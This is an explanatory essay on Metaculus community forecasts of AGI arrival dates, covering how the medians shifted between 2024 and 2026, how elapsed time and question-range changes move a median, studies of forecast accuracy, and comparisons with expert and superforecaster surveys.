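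The general median has since gone back and forth. Metaculus put it at the start of 2032 on 22 December 2024. By 22 February 2025 it had moved 21 months earlier, and by the end of October it had moved more than three years later again. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, describes the same swing across the field. He says OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, convinced many people that AGI was close, and that opinion shifted back in the second half of 2025. Between March 2026 and about the middle of that year, the median moved almost two years earlier.

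The forecast on the weak question moved less. Its median in Metaculus' figures was December 2026 around the end of 2024 and May 2027 in July 2025. The median changed by only two weeks from then to the end of August, but by six months over the next two months. The upper quartile barely moved, from October 2029 at the end of 2024 to November 2029 a year and a half later. Over the same period, the range between the quartiles on the general question narrowed from nearly sixteen years to eight and a half.

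The figures in each column don't all describe quite the same event, because Metaculus relaxed the SAT criterion on one question and the question-answering criterion on the other after forecasting had begun. Looser criteria should have moved the medians earlier, if at all.

### The shorter range of the general question

Metaculus also changed the range of dates on the general AGI question. On 22 February 2025, the range still ran to 24 December 2199, but by early 2026 the closing date was in January 2080. During 2025, the question's median forecast moved about three years further into the future, and the new range might be the reason.

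Moving the upper bound from 2199 to 2080 probably didn't cause most of the shift in the median. If Metaculus carries the existing forecasts over correctly, any probability between those dates becomes part of "later or never", and the cumulative probability at every earlier date stays the same, so the median shouldn't change. In February 2025, three-quarters of the probability lay before April 2038, so the change affected a part of the curve far from the median. The weak question's median had also moved to a later date during 2025, even though that question still ran to 2200 in October.

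The median may still have jumped slightly when the range changed, but the dates in the table are too far apart to show it. If the 201 points of a stored forecast are evenly spaced in time, the change cut the gap between points from nearly eleven months to about three and a half, and redrawing an old curve on the finer scale could have moved its median by a few months. The extra precision is also a plausible reason for the change. Hardly any forecasters were using the 22nd century, with only 1.7% of the forecast beyond 2199, and the dates people argue about took up a small part of the range.

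## The community median as evidence about AI timelines

Our World in Data brought Metaculus's question on general AI to a wide readership. In *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, which the World Economic Forum republished, Roser (2023) reported that in November 2022 Metaculus forecasters saw an even chance of AGI by 2040. He presented this alongside surveys of AI researchers and an estimate that the analyst Ajeya Cotra extrapolated from trends in computing power. He concluded that most people who study the subject give transformative AI a 50% chance within 50 years. Roser warned that definitions differ a great deal and sent readers to the question page for the criteria, but he gave no range around 2040. Despite his warning, his conclusion also combines forecasts of a system that passes four tests with forecasts of a system that transforms the world.

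In July 2023, The Decoder reported in a headline that Metaculus "predicts human-like AI by 2026". The date was the median on the weak AGI question, so forecasters thought a later date just as likely as an earlier one. The article explained that the question was about a weaker form of general AI, but the headline left out both points. The question was still open at the end of January 2026.

Ånestrand (2025), in *Forecasting AGI*, was more careful. He gave a median around the middle of 2030 and a middle 50% range of December 2026 to March 2039, listed all four criteria, and warned that a system could meet them and still be unable to replace human workers. His one slip was calling the ends of that range the quartiles of "the individual predictions". They are quartiles of the combined forecast, so they include each forecaster's own uncertainty as well as the disagreement between forecasters.

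The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has probably done the most to publicise the trend in the median. A graph in its article *Shrinking AGI timelines* is captioned as showing a fall "from 50 years to five years" in four years. The caption is out of date, because the article's text gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 as of February 2026, which was seven years away. The text also gives a 25% chance by 2029 and criticises the Metaculus criteria. *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes only that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, and that none of the forecasts it reviews is especially reliable.

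Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay, reprints that graph but also shows the whole Metaculus distribution, and argues against summarising such forecasts by a single year. Almost anyone who hears "four years" will think of roughly three to five, even if the speaker sees a 10% chance of AI arriving within one year and a 10% chance of it taking more than 25. The latest median on the general AGI question, November 2030, sounds similarly precise, but a quarter of the probability lies after October 2036.

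### Why a median moves

Much of the median's fall from 50 years to five probably came from people changing their minds. But a median can also move because different people are forecasting, because the range of the question changed, or because time passed and the event didn't happen.

Turnover among forecasters is hard to rule out on Metaculus, where a few dozen recent forecasts can hold half the weight. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) rules out turnover by comparing the answers about AI's impact that the same 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart. On a ten-level scale, the average rose by 0.20 for the experts and 0.39 for the superforecasters. Outsiders can't make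 the same comparison for the AGI questions because Metaculus shows the public only the combined forecast, as niplav points out in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*.

The effect of time is easier to calculate. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance in every year in which it hasn't happened yet. The median is always about 6.6 years away, because 0.9^6.6 is about one half. Each year without the event therefore moves the median date one year later.

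Another forecaster spreads the probability evenly over the next 20 years, which puts the median ten years away. If a year passes without the event, 19 years remain and the median is 9.5 years away, or 10.5 years from the original starting point. The median date moves half a year later with each year that passes without the event.

More generally, if F is the forecaster's original cumulative probability and the event hasn't happened by date t, the new median m satisfies

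F(m) = (1 + F(t)) / 2.

If general AI has not arrived by time t and the forecaster updates only on that fact, the median m moves later by f(t) / (2·f(m)) years per calendar year, where f is the original probability per year. The median hardly moves if the original forecast put almost no probability on the near future and most of it around one distant decade. It can move later by more than a year each year if the forecast put much of the probability on the near future and spread the rest over a long tail.

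Neither of these forecasters has made a mistake or changed their mind about how AI will develop. The one who gives 10% a year is 90% confident of quoting a later median next year. A median that keeps moving later is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting. The probability of arrival by a fixed deadline is better to track, because a forecaster should not expect it to rise or fall on average, which is not true of the median date. For this forecaster, the chance of arrival within ten years starts at 65%. After one year, the chance of meeting the same deadline is 61% if general AI has not arrived and 100% if it has. The average of these two figures, weighted by their probabilities, is still 65%.

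Between February 2025 and the middle of 2026, the median on the general AGI question moved seven months later, from April 2030 to November 2030. About 17 months passed, so the time remaining fell from about 5.1 years to 4.3. If forecasters had assumed a constant chance of AGI arriving in each year that it had not yet arrived, the passage of time alone would have moved the median 17 months later. If they had spread the probability evenly over a fixed range of dates, the median would have moved about eight and a half months later.

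In February 2025 the question's lower quartile was October 2026, so roughly a fifth of the probability lay on dates that had passed by the middle of 2026. Dropping that fifth and keeping the rest of the curve would have moved the median to the date where the old forecast reached 60%, around 2032. The actual median in mid-2026 was more than a year earlier. Forecasters seem to have come to expect AI to progress faster over those 17 months, even though the median date moved later. Stale forecasts could produce the same pattern by leaving probability on past dates, but they can't account for much of it here, because only a quarter of the probability in mid-2026 lay before March 2028, and that quarter also covered the next 20 months.

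The passage of time explains much less of the swings in between. The median moved 38 months later from February to October 2025, and the shape of the February forecast accounts for perhaps a year of that. Between March and the middle of 2026, the median moved 22 months earlier. The passage of time can't move it earlier, so either people changed their minds or different people were forecasting.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

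Nobody can yet score the AGI medians, so the evidence comes from other questions about AI. In 2023, three Metaculus employees reviewed all the AI questions the platform had resolved, 64 with yes/no answers and 88 with answers on a continuous scale.

For the continuous questions, they used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). With the question's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score for an outcome y is

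CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 from the outcome onwards and 0 before it. Lower is better. Unlike the log score that Metaculus uses for points, this one gives credit for near misses. The Community Prediction averaged 0.096, against 0.172 for a flat forecast. Someone who bets everything on a single value scores the distance by which it misses, so 0.096 is about as good as one guess that is wrong by a tenth of the range. On a sixty-year range, that would be nearly six years.

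The difference from the flat forecast is too large to be luck, but a flat forecast is easy to beat when the range is wide, since no serious forecaster thought AGI as likely in 2190 as in 2030. Resolved date questions are also an unrepresentative sample, because a question whose range extends decades into the future can have resolved already only if the event came early in that range.

The record on yes/no questions was weaker. An analysis from March 2023 had found a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% earns 0.25. Metaculus objected that the analysis covered only some of the questions, and its own calculation on all 64 gave 0.207. The employees had an interest in the result, but they acknowledged that a good record across AI questions doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on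 any particular one.

Prize money doesn't seem to have made forecasts much more accurate. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a contest that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned. The platform's forecast, weighted by forecasters' track records, had an average log score of 0.70 when questions closed. A flat forecast scores zero, and the average for all continuous questions on the site was 2.17. About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat one. Prieto found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

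These studies are now old, and they mostly covered short forecasts. Prieto found no clear loss of accuracy as horizons lengthened from under a year to about two years. niplav collected about 45,000 yes/no forecasts from each of two sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook, and found that later forecasts on the same question were generally more accurate. None of the studies covered forecasts more than ten years ahead, and niplav knew of no large set of resolved forecasts that did. In 2020, forecasters gave a median of 2050 for the weak question, and forecasts that far ahead had almost no track record. A median four years ahead has only slightly more evidence behind it.

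Recent evidence mostly suggests that forecasters underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts and those of several groups against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

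The largest forecasting misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. As late as that summer, top forecasters had given AI only a 5% chance of solving one in 2026, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere fail, though he notes that some experts disagree.

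Moving the AGI medians earlier to correct for this may be a mistake. The weak question's 2023 median passed without a resolution during the same years in which AI was beating most forecasts. Forecasters can underestimate the technology and still name too early a date for the resolution, because the AGI questions resolve only once somebody runs or vouches for an odd combination of tests, while benchmark scores and revenue figures come out regardless of any Metaculus question. Todd's list also includes a cautious forecast that has been right so far. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

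### Other forecasts and other definitions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, is the closest comparison. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months, and some of them forecast the date of a system that could pass four tests. Three of the tests come from Metaculus's general question, and the fourth, the Atari game, comes from the other Metaculus question and replaces the model Ferrari. 80,000 Hours treats the four tests as the Metaculus definition, although neither question uses that combination.

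In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar and the institute give a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. On the day the tournament's forecasts closed, 31 October 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the general one. (The general median had been in 2057 at some earlier point that year, so most of its famous fall came before the release of ChatGPT at the end of November.)

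The superforecasters and the Metaculus community really did disagree about dates. The superforecasters expected the tournament's system twenty years later than the Metaculus community expected the one in the general AGI question, even though the tournament's criteria were probably easier because its system didn't have to assemble anything.

In spring 2026, the institute asked the LEAP panel when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labour and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median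 was 2047.

| Forecast | Made in | What the system must do | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak question | October 2022 | Four tests, including the Atari game | 2028 |
| Metaculus, general question | October 2022 | Four harder tests, including the model car | 2040 |
| Tournament, experts | October 2022 | Three of the harder tests and the Atari game | 2046 |
| Tournament, superforecasters | October 2022 | The same | 2060 |
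| Metaculus, general question | About mid-2026 | Four harder tests, including the model car | November 2030 |
| LEAP, experts | Spring 2026 | Outperform professionals at affordable cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The LEAP medians are conditional on AGI arriving this century, while the Metaculus median includes the chance that it doesn't. With an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 for the experts. Including that chance in both medians widens the gap between LEAP and Metaculus from 20 years to about 27.

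Much of that gap probably comes from the definitions. After the 2022 tournament, its organisers asked participants for the probability of AGI by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or a comparably profound transformation. The superforecasters' median was 13%, yet those who had forecast the four tests gave a median date of 2060, which implies a better than even chance by 2070. The comparison is imperfect because the follow-up survey included more people and offered no rewards, but a difference that large is hard to explain without the change of definition.

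Nobody has put both definitions to the same people in 2026, so we can't tell how much of the gap between Metaculus and LEAP would remain if both used the same definition. If panellists like those Todd scored have underestimated progress on benchmarks and revenue, their 2050 date may be too late as well. Even so, averaging 2030 and 2050 would not give a consensus, because the two dates refer to different events.

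### Objections to relying on the median

80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus forecasters are unusually interested in AI, and that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to answer. This is plausible, but less self-selected groups haven't done better. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that the tournament's superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its AI experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Interest in AI brings knowledge as well as bias, and in the last few years the knowledge seems to have mattered more. Enthusiasts could still be wrong about robotics or the remaining steps to AGI.

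Weak incentives are harder to fix, because careful work on a question that stays open until 2080 earns almost no points. The tournament tried to solve this with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the answers of other skilled forecasters. This lets organisers reward a forecast about 2060 without waiting until 2060, but it also rewards guessing what other people believe. Given the results of Prieto's prize contest, it's not clear that better incentives would change the median much. They might do more to make people revisit old forecasts.

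Many readers care about AI that can do most jobs or speed up research, and the criteria measure neither. 80,000 Hours calls them too strict, because they include robotics, and too lax, because they don't test whether a system can work independently for long periods or have new scientific ideas. The best defence is that a question needs definite criteria to be scored, and that the forecasters seem to expect important changes around the time these criteria are met. In related Metaculus questions, the median forecast is that superintelligence will arrive 28 months after weak AGI, and that only 39.7% of Americans will be employed five years after AGI, compared with around 60% in recent years. But only 28 people answered the employment question.

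That defence was stronger when AGI seemed far away. In 2020, when the median was decades off, a gap of a few years between passing the tests and transforming the economy hardly mattered. With the median now about four years away, a delay in passing the model Ferrari test could be as long as the whole forecast. Forethought's essay compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which has a clear outline from the valley but no edge that a climber can find. Hikers in the valley could still plan a route around the cloud. In the same way, the median is more useful for noticing a large change over several years than for deciding whether AGI will come in 2029 or 2031.

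The last objection is herding. Forecasters can see the community median when they answer, and some copy it. Copying can't have been too dominant, since the general median moved by more than a year and a half in each direction within little more than a year. But the median also influences forecasters outside Metaculus. Hadshar and the institute quote the written reasoning of one tournament team, which listed the Metaculus forecast among the better arguments for early dates and thought it "may be wise to defer somewhat" to such sources. The team also cited the recent fall in the Metaculus medians. 80,000 Hours finds that all five of its groups have shortened their timelines, but this amounts to fewer than five independent pieces of evidence, because the groups follow the same news and some read one another's forecasts.
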